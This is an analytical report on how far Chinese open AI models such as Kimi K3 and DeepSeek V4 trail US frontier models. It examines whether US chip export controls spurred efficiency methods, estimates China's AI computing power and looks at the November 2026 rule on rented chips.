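Several groups have estimated the lag using different tests. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds when a closed model first reached each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis index. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers only attacks on computer systems.

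| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own judgement of V4-Pro, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | V4-Pro | 2.2 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Average for leading open models | 3 months, or about 7 points |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
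| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyberattacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

All but the first compare open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with US ones. In 2026 this makes little difference, because the best open models are Chinese, but an open-closed comparison leaves out any better model that a Chinese company keeps closed.

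The difference between public and private benchmarks is the most informative part of the table. A developer can practise for a public benchmark by training its model on similar tasks, which is much harder when the questions are secret. If the lag doubles on secret questions, the short estimates from public scores probably understate it. CAISI also seems to have been less impressed by V4-Pro, judging by a Hacker News post that shared NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) under a headline describing open models as behind and the gap as widening. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months looks honest, since it is longer than the 2.2 months an outsider calculated for the same model.

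A single release can also change the lag a great deal. One of these analyses finds the longest lag, almost ten months, at the release of DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, while another finds the shortest at the release of R1 less than four weeks later.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which a leading company finds something new and jumps ahead, the others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the AI agent period. They conclude that the time halves with each period. Three periods are limited evidence for that trend, and the latest figure rises to 6 months if GPT-5.2 is the starting point. These figures also measure how long followers take to reach the leader's earlier level.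 K3 beat Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work.

Even the longer estimates of the gap count against Amodei's January 2025 prediction that the top tier of reasoning models would soon stop being crowded. Almost two years later, Chinese models are still only months behind.

### Why the gap is narrow

In the July debate, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said Moonshot's small, talented team and its research on reinforcement learning, architecture and data made up for much of the shortage. He also pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. The evidence on K3 supports both points, though the efficiency gain was ordinary and the reported number of chips was not small.

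Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on its models' outputs on an industrial scale, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. According to Moonshot's technical report, however, earlier Kimi models wrote many of K3's training examples. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* adds that Moonshot then trained nine specialised teacher models in-house and combined them into K3. This doesn't rule out the use of American models' outputs at an earlier stage.

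Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is unlikely to be the main explanation for K3's performance. Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last part of training, if at all. Any distillation would have relied mostly on older models such as Opus 4.8, which K3 beats on most benchmarks. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought the results "impossible to explain through distillation alone", so distillation may still have contributed.

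Some coverage, including The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, treats the weak score on security flaws as a sign of copying. Copying would explain the score, because US models refuse many such tasks and so provide few answers to learn from. But a laboratory that had paid little attention to hacking would get the same score. K3.1 Pro then performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, a June model, on three of AISI's simulated networks, so whatever had held K3 back was not hard to fix.

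It is also easier to follow than to lead, even without copying any outputs. Epoch AI lists several ways that knowledge spreads: researchers gossip, change jobs, and reconstruct methods from public information. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, because other laboratories then work on it. Moonshot likewise learned from DeepSeek. K3's compressed cache, its way of balancing work between experts and its division into shared and specialised experts all build on DeepSeek's published research.

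The ease of following probably explains more of the narrow gap than anything else. If K3 took a twenty-fourth of Grok 4's computation and is at least as good, the normal threefold gain in efficiency per year is far too small to account for it. The LessWrong estimate, that the computation needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year for developers who are catching up, would be enough. The ease of following also fits what happened in 2026, when Chinese models kept arriving a few months late and fell further behind in points whenever the US companies sped up. But a follower still needs enough chips to use what it has learned, and Moonshot apparently had at least 20,000.

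### Unreleased models and users

The published scores understate the US lead, because the leading US companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Counting from February puts K3 five months behind, rather than the five weeks counted from Fable 5's release. Moonshot also needed some time between training and release, so the true gap is somewhat shorter than five months. Such delays are not new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it.

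The gap between Chinese and US companies seems larger in their capacity to serve users than in the quality of their models. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power. K3 cost $15 per million output tokens, about 18 times DeepSeek's reduced price for V4-Pro, although it uses only twice as many parameters per token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 was not priced at a discount, in sharp contrast to R1. K3 also generates a lot of text before it answers. Artificial Analysis measured its average cost at $0.94 per task, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about half of Opus 4.8's $1.80.

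K3's size makes the shortage worse. At four bits each, its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 connected chips. If Moonshot used all 20,000 of Alibaba's chips to serve K3, it would have about 310 such groups for users worldwide and no chips left to train K4.

Moonshot can let others do some of this work, since any company with enough chips may download K3 and sell access to it under its licence. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and has an obvious interest in the matter, thinks the shortage is part of the reason Chinese companies publish their models.

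## Whether scarcity caused the efficiency methods, and who gained from them

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, has said that the shortage of chips also forced the company to focus on fundamental research and efficiency. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Zhang said at the World Economic Forum, as Gordon (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*. If the same is true of other Chinese laboratories, the export controls helped produce the methods that now weaken those controls. But many of these methods are public, so American companies can use them too.

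### Induced innovation

Economists call the effect Zhang describes induced innovation. John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. A company that spends $10 million a year on chips saves $1 million with a method that needs 10% fewer chips. If chip prices triple, the same method saves $3 million, and it may be worth paying engineers $2 million to develop it. Under the export controls, a Chinese company can't legally buy more of the best chips at any price, so freeing some of its existing ones is worth even more.

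The theory is about the direction of invention, so a company short of chips may still make less progress overall. Research on environmental rules makes the same distinction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of compliance. It also cites a 2017 review, which concluded that such rules can encourage cleaner technology but generally have small effects on competitiveness. Export controls are a harder case because BIS, unlike environmental regulators, doesn't want companies to adapt successfully.

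### Forks and papers after the export controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a Chinese response on GitHub, the main website for sharing software. They counted forks, which are copies of a project that developers make in their own accounts to use or change. They compared the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

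Around these events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among developers associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls, as expected if they were the cause. Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other software, so a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub can't explain the result.

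They call this an association, and there are good reasons not to claim more. They infer a developer's country from the time of day, counting forks made through hour 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. If they used UTC, the standard for GitHub's records, the Chinese group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. The Chinese group also covers 18 hours of the day, compared with six for the American group, which makes a larger absolute rise in the Chinese group more likely.

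Other events may also have had an effect. DeepSeek published V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, and that release would have led Chinese developers to copy language-model projects whatever BIS had done. Forking a project also does not in itself involve inventing anything.

Jin and colleagues come closer to measuring invention with a second test. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for terms such as "quantization", "memory footprint" and "edge device", and sorted the matches into six topics related to saving computing power or memory. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese output of papers on these topics grew relative to American output.

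But Jin and colleagues subtracted the number of American contributions from the number of Chinese ones. If Chinese researchers went from 100 to 200 papers in every field of AI, and Americans from 100 to 120, the difference would rise by 80 in each field, although nobody had moved towards efficiency. Chinese AI research did grow much faster than American research in these years, as they show themselves. The share of each country's papers that are about efficiency would have been a better measure. They also counted every author separately, so a topic with larger Chinese teams looks more Chinese.

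### A cluster with slow links from 2021

DeepSeek's history is evidence against the view that export controls caused its efficiency methods. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster of 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek's engineers designed and built around 2021, before the first controls. They could have bought Nvidia's standard A100 servers, in which NVLink connects all eight chips. Instead, they chose a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into a PCIe slot, and they gave each server one network card, so its eight chips shared 25 GB/s of network bandwidth.

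| | Fire-Flyer 2 | Nvidia's standard design |
|---|---|---|
| Measured 16-bit speed per chip | 220 TFLOP/s | 263 TFLOP/s |
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| Network switches for the cluster | 122 | 1,320 |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Relative cost of the cluster | 50 | 100 |

The cluster delivered about two thirds more computing for the same money, as long as the slow links didn't hold it up. To avoid such delays, the engineers wrote software that uses the servers' ordinary processors to add up the chips' corrections while the chips keep calculating. An and colleagues report that this software was faster on the cluster's hardware than NCCL, Nvidia's standard library for communication between chips. DeepSeek later took the same approach with V3 on the H800, and Zhao and Deng, the first two names on its paper about V3's hardware, had also worked on Fire-Flyer.

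An and colleagues give cost and energy as their reasons. This is still induced innovation, since the expense of the equipment led engineers to find a way to do without it, but the cause was Nvidia's prices rather than export controls. So in 2022 BIS happened to restrict the property this team had the most practice working without. A company that had always bought Nvidia's standard servers would probably have coped less well.

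Slow links were an easier choice in 2021, when most of the cluster's models had under a billion parameters and needed little communication. An and colleagues added NVLink bridges between pairs of chips once they began training large language models. Their paper came out in August 2024, so some of the software it describes may be newer than the controls. Fire-Flyer shows that the team's approach predates the controls, which may still have led DeepSeek to take it further.

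Zhang's remark has a similar problem, because Moonshot is a startup, and startups usually can't buy as many chips as Google, with or without export controls. Moonshot raised $2 billion in May 2026, according to Gordon, but that was after Zhang spoke. Liang's statement that DeepSeek lacked chips, not money, is better evidence that the controls mattered.

### Efficiency research with plenty of chips

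Google has worked on efficiency for years despite having more computing power than any Chinese laboratory, which suggests that the export controls were not the main reason for this research. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes sliding-window attention, which Google uses in Gemma 3 and the Seattle-based Allen Institute for AI uses in Olmo 3. In most layers, the model compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones, such as the last 4,096. Using five such layers for every layer with full attention shrinks the KV cache for a text of 256,000 tokens by more than 80 per cent.

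DeepSeek also relied on other people's efficiency methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 17 innovations that went into V3, only five of which DeepSeek developed. Barnett warns that even this probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because companies tend to cite their own work. V3's extra module for predicting a token further ahead, for example, builds on research from Meta.

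Big American companies have their own reasons to save memory. Memory has lagged behind computing speed even on Nvidia's best chips, so it is scarce for these companies too. Serving each user also costs them money, and a smaller cache lowers that cost.

A sharper test is whether DeepSeek's methods saved whatever BIS had restricted.

| DeepSeek's method | Date | What it saves | What BIS had restricted by then |
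|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-Flyer 2's communication software | From 2021 | Link traffic | None of this |
| Latent attention in V2 | May 2024 | Memory | Link speed, then computing speed |
| Four-server routing and training without tensor parallelism in V3 | December 2024 | Link traffic | Link speed, for the H800s it trained on |
| V4's compressed attention and Engram | 2026 | Memory | HBM, then the H20 |

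The methods in V3 and V4, unlike the two earlier ones, fit the theory that scarcity caused them. Latent attention fits a looser version of the theory, in which chips in general were scarce, because by 2024 DeepSeek couldn't legally buy more H800s, and serving more users per chip reduces the number of chips needed, whatever their type. V4's methods are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers everywhere were trying to handle longer texts by then.

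The controls most clearly affected V3's training, where DeepSeek's engineers give the slow NVLink as the reason for one of their main decisions. High prices and competition would probably have been enough to motivate most of the other methods. The controls probably made efficiency a higher priority in China, but there is little evidence that they increased total invention there.

### Adoption outside China

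Nvidia has adopted DeepEP, DeepSeek's software for moving tokens to their experts and back. *NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia engineers adapted the fast mode that DeepEP uses for serving users and built it into NCCL. They cut the memory it needs by about a factor of ten, and in their tests on H100s it was about as fast as the original. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes DeepEP as one of the options in Nvidia's main training software. The search company Perplexity has its own version of DeepEP.

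DeepSeek and Nvidia borrowed from each other. DeepSeek built the first version of DeepEP on an Nvidia library that lets chips write directly into one another's memory. It built the second on another Nvidia library, NCCL, according to *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026). Each company improved the other's work, and H100 owners got faster software for a problem that DeepSeek had faced on H800s.

The French company Mistral reused most of DeepSeek-V3's design. Raschka writes that Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, uses V3's architecture, and the dimensions listed by ApX, a third-party website, agree with this. Both models have 61 layers, represent each token as 7,168 numbers, and use 128 attention heads with a compressed cache of 512 numbers per layer. Their total parameter counts are also close, at 675 billion for Large 3 and 671 billion for V3.

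Mistral's Large 3 differs from DeepSeek's V3 mainly in its experts. Large 3 has 128 experts per layer and sends each token to four of them, while V3 has 256 and sends each token to eight. Large 3's experts are twice as wide, so the amount of arithmetic stays the same. Raschka says that larger experts speed up serving. Sending each token to half as many experts also halves the traffic, so Large 3 puts less load on the links between chips, although Mistral had no need to reduce it. Mistral trained the model on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which The Decoder reports were about 3,000 H200s with full-speed NVLink.

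An American startup, Arcee, used a similar arrangement of many small experts in its Trinity Large model and combined it with the sliding windows of Gemma and Olmo. There is less evidence that sparse attention has spread outside China. Raschka finds DeepSeek's version in GLM-5, but that model comes from Z.ai, another Chinese company. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V3* page lists V3 and V3.2 among the designs its training software supports. This support makes the designs easy to copy, but it doesn't prove that anyone has copied them.

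Other American companies use the finished models instead of the methods. Gordon reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Both companies benefited from Moonshot's training without needing the chips for it.

Jin and colleagues find that researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese open models in papers at similar rates, but American patents almost never mention them. They suspect that companies' lawyers prefer to leave Chinese models out. Timing may explain part of the gap, since American patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months and DeepSeek became famous only in January 2025.

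None of these adopters is among the field's leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether they use latent attention or whether they already had something better when DeepSeek published it.

### Whether sharing cancels the advantage

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the standard account of the access and performance effects. Better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and improve the model that a given budget buys (the performance effect). For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

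If all developers benefit equally, the biggest spender stays ahead and is the first to reach each new ability. Sharing a method does cancel its inventor's advantage in this sense. But it doesn't stop the others from reaching that ability later. If the leader has R times as much computing power, and shared progress makes training g times as efficient each year, a follower who gets no new chips reaches the leader's present level after

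delay in years = log R ÷ log g

With ten times the computing power, the delay is about 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year. It falls to between seven and ten months at the 16- to 60-fold annual gains that a LessWrong post found for developers who are catching up. The ratio of computing power is still ten, so faster shared progress does not affect a policy of staying ahead, but it weakens a policy of keeping a dangerous ability out of China for as long as possible.

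Pilz and colleagues add that a leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so more computing power barely helps. In direct contests, such as trading, even a small lead may matter a great deal. Military uses probably include both kinds of task.

They also doubt that developers benefit equally, because the leading companies have become more secretive. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers, but DeepSeek has to rely on leaks, new staff and its own research to find out what those companies know. If a leading company has already discovered a method privately, DeepSeek's publication gives it nothing new and mostly helps other developers that are behind.

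There is a good argument that some methods help their inventor more than other users, even after publication. Suppose a training step takes 8 seconds of arithmetic and 6 of data transfer on chips with slow links, but 8 and 2 on chips with fast links. A method that runs all the transfers during the arithmetic cuts both steps to 8 seconds. Training becomes 1.75 times as fast on the slow-link chips but only 1.25 times as fast on the fast-link chips.

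The same can happen with memory. If a model's parameters fill 48 gigabytes, a chip with 64 gigabytes has 16 left for users' KV caches. Halving the size of the parameters leaves 40 gigabytes, enough for 2.5 times as many users. On a chip with 288 gigabytes, the same change increases the free space by only 10 per cent, from 240 to 264 gigabytes.

So a rival with plenty of memory or fast links can adopt the method but gains less from it than a developer without them. But that developer's extra gain ends once all the transfers are hidden behind computation, and many of the published methods are useful to everyone. The bottleneck in V3's training was the InfiniBand between servers, which was just as slow in a standard H100 cluster. This is presumably why Nvidia wanted DeepEP.

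### Gains that grow with scale

Other methods help the side with more computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the sources of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced components of a small modern model with older ones and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same quality. Most components changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all the tested changes together came to a factor of 7.9.

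They then trained models of different sizes and found that one gain grew with scale. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 7.9 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at a low level of quality and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating that trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. The other gain that depends on scale, a factor of 3.7 at those budgets, came from a better rule for dividing computation between more parameters and more text. Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6, and multiplying the three gives a total of roughly 3,400.

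For very small training runs, the same decade of research may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from faster hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with large budgets far more than those with small budgets.

A method like this widens the gap when both sides adopt it. In the table, side A starts with ten times the computing power of side B. In the last row, the assumed gain doubles with every tenfold increase in computation.

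| Method that both sides adopt | B's gain | A's gain | A's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally useful to both | 3 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Hides transfers, and B has slower links | 1.75 times | 1.25 times | 7 times |
| Gain grows with scale | 3 times | 6 times | 20 times |

It is unclear whether any of the Chinese methods belong in the last row. The scale-dependent gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, which both American and Chinese companies did long ago. They didn't test mixture-of-experts models, but assumed from other research that these are twice as efficient at every scale. Their study ends in 2023, before latent or sparse attention. The largest Transformer in their scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so their figures for 2023 budgets extrapolate far beyond the models they tested.

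Ho and colleagues had already searched published results for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible, but they compared many different models, which makes such an effect harder to see than in a controlled experiment.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but offers another explanation for it. The paper illustrates how scale could matter with an extreme formula in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 100 achieves nothing, but if T is 100, it raises capability tenfold. Researchers may have developed algorithms that help more at larger scale because they expected their computing power to keep growing. This would be induced innovation in reverse, with invention following the plentiful input. If so, laboratories that expect to stay short of chips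 could look for methods that work best in smaller runs.

### The computing power that new methods require

Chinese laboratories also need chips to invent new methods, though often not many. Even a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied. Nine took almost no computation, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers didn't have to train a model to check the result. Barnett infers that the export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China.

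Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak would complete in a little over a day. Researchers therefore used very little computing power to discover the method with the largest known scale-dependent gain, although getting its full benefit took enormous training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods look unimpressive in small experiments, so a laboratory with few chips might drop them too early. For example, OpenAI researchers published the first version of the rule for dividing computation between parameters and training text in 2020, but they got it wrong, partly because their models were too small. Others corrected it two years later.

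Barnett's figures are also low in one respect, because they include only published experiments. They leave out failed ideas and most of the later work to check that a method still helps in a large model. The requirements are rising, and if the trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

DeepSeek's A100s and the H800s from V3's cluster are together equivalent to about 5,200 H100s, enough to run five such experiments at a time if it used them for nothing else. A company with 500,000 H100s could run 500.

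## The chip shortage of 2026 and the rule on rented computing power

Defenders of the export controls often argue that a country's total computing power matters more than the quality of its best model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees. A country with ten times as much computing power as another, and equally good models, can put ten times as many of them to work. RAND thought the United States had roughly that advantage over China in May 2025.

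Chinese companies have struggled to serve all their users. DeepSeek and Moonshot ran short of capacity after launching new models in 2026. Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, had to limit new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of the earlier daily number, according to the Asia Society commentary. It is less clear how large the national shortage is and how much of it the export controls caused.

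### Counting China's chips

Nobody has published a full count of China's AI chips, but estimates for most sources of supply add up to a rough total for the end of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs by the start of 2026. A 910B is roughly 0.4 times as fast as an H100 and a 910C roughly 0.8 times, so these chips equal about 600,000 H100s. Huawei's output in 2026 adds the equivalent of another 880,000. Some of those chips won't be running by December, but other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, also supply chips.

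Legal imports from Nvidia are harder to estimate. CSIS put Nvidia's sales to China at more than $9 billion in the year when the A800 and H800 were available. At an assumed $25,000 each, that is about 360,000 chips, with the computing speed of 115,000 H100s if they were all A800s and 360,000 if they were all H800s. The H20 adds little computing speed, because even a million of them match only 150,000 H100s.

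Illegal imports may be much larger. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million of them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do nearly twice as much computing per watt, so if all the chips were Blackwells, they would match the computing power of about 2 million H100s.

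The public evidence for this comes from trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first place it ships the server. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but not as an export to China in Taiwan's. China reports importing Taiwanese servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Many of these are ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But those that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues take as a sign that many contain AI chips.

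They put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, that would be 220,000 chips, which need about 0.4 gigawatts. The trade statistics support roughly a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest depends on earlier years, other routes and SemiAnalysis's private data, which the company sells and outsiders can't check. Still, the amounts are clearly large. According to the Asia Society, one US indictment in a case involving the server maker Supermicro concerns $2.5 billion by itself.

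Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) projected that this rented capacity would reach about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later, as Kok, Yew and Ng report in *Jensen Huang is back* (2026). IFP made the projection before BIS restricted such rentals in November.

| Source of supply | H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 |
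|---|---|
| Huawei's chips | About 1.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, imported legally | 0.2 to 0.5 million |
| Nvidia chips, imported illegally | 1 to 2 million |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million |
| Total | 3.7 to 5 million |

On these figures, rented chips make up 20 to 27 per cent of the total. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the share at roughly 30 per cent. If her share and IFP's figure of one million rented chips are both right, the total is only about 3.3 million, and the estimate in one of the other rows is too high. It is most likely the estimate for illegal imports, which is the least certain.

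### The American lead

Recent estimates of the US lead are slightly lower than RAND's. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), at roughly seven to one. If these ratios compare the chips located in each country, China has 2.7 to 4 million H100-equivalents and the United States has 19 to 36 million.

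The lower end of that range is probably too low. Epoch AI's comparison with Huawei implies that Nvidia alone made more than 22 million H100-equivalents in 2026. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), almost three quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If the United States got the same share of Nvidia's output, it added more than 16 million H100-equivalents in 2026, not counting older chips or chips Google designs for itself. The US lead may therefore be larger than seven to one.

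The Foundation for American Innovation predicted in early 2025 that the US lead in hardware would grow as China's stockpiles aged. The ratios published since then, ten, nine and seven, show no sign of growth. They don't show that the lead has shrunk either, because different people estimated them, probably with different methods.

A national total also overstates what any one company can use. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If five American developers shared a ninefold lead equally, each would have 1.8 times as much computing power as all of China. To pool its chips, China would have to take them from Alibaba, Tencent and others, which use many of them to serve customers. But for a single military or research project, the national ratio may not reliably show which country has more computing power available.

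### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could legally rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. A company in Beijing could therefore train a model on H100s in Malaysia, as long as the chips stayed there.

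BIS changed its rule on rented computing power on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count too if their ultimate parent is based in one of these countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the agency will judge applications case by case, so the rule isn't a complete ban.

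The rule also applies to data centres that already have their chips. According to Morrison Foerster, an owner or operator that later starts providing this much capacity to Chinese customers needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Those already providing it before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. That description would probably cover distant sites that train one model together using methods like Google's. Unconnected data centres would count separately.

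BIS also began requiring licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers the risk of smuggling there unusually high. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

The rule does not cover all rented computing power. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media, because it considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so data centre operators have to know what their customers use them for. Data centres in the United States also appear to fall outside the rule, since no chip leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

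### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The cluster totaled 32.4 million TPP, or 2.7 times the threshold. The 20,000 chips that Moonshot reportedly uses at Alibaba would total 26 times the threshold if they are H200s.

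BIS now counts only computing speed, so slowing a chip's links or removing memory no longer helps a seller stay under the limit. The H800's slower links would not change the total, and neither would the H200's larger and faster memory. Engineers can still get more out of 760 chips, but that does not reduce the computing speed BIS counts for them.

Smaller clusters can still train good models if the developer accepts a longer training run. The table shows how long the main training run of several models would take on 758 H100s, assuming the same speed per chip as in V3's training. The figure for K3 also depends on the earlier guess about its training text.

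| Model | Estimated FLOP | Training time at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash (April 2026) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 months |
| V3 (December 2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 months |
| V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 months |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| K3 (July 2026) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 years |

A company would hardly want to wait 14 months to train V4-Pro at the threshold, since the model would be outdated by the time it was finished. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek rates about level with V4-Pro before fine-tuning, would take about six months. DeepSeek's better methods thus more than halved the time needed to train a model of similar quality at the threshold in the five months between the two releases.

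Efficient algorithms weaken this kind of limit. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, 760 H100s will do as much in a year's time as about 2,300 do now. BIS would have to cut the threshold to about 250 H100s to keep the same abilities out of reach. The rule still keeps Chinese companies behind American ones, which have the same methods without the limit. But BIS writes that it wants to keep Chinese companies from training or running models that could help design weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and for that purpose a fixed threshold loses its effect fairly quickly.

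### The first weeks

Tencent and Alibaba responded within days. Tencent said less computing power could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November. The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target for new data centres.

Lenders and suppliers also became cautious. According to Kok and colleagues, bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

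These are early signs, and most are plans or warnings. Companies also like to blame missed targets on outside causes. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers can continue until February without a licence, and nobody knows how many licences BIS will grant after that. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the threshold.

Some of the pressure on rentals, including the shortage of chips, came before the rule of 19 November. A week earlier, Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that Nvidia's partners abroad faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers. Nvidia may have acted because it expected new restrictions, but Chinese companies were already competing for overseas capacity.

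If Chinese companies lost all the chips they rent abroad, the country would lose a fifth to a quarter of its computing power. Algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year would make up for that in about three months, though it would help American companies just as much. The effect on the growth of China's computing power would be larger. IFP had expected rented capacity to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, twice what Huawei made in 2026.

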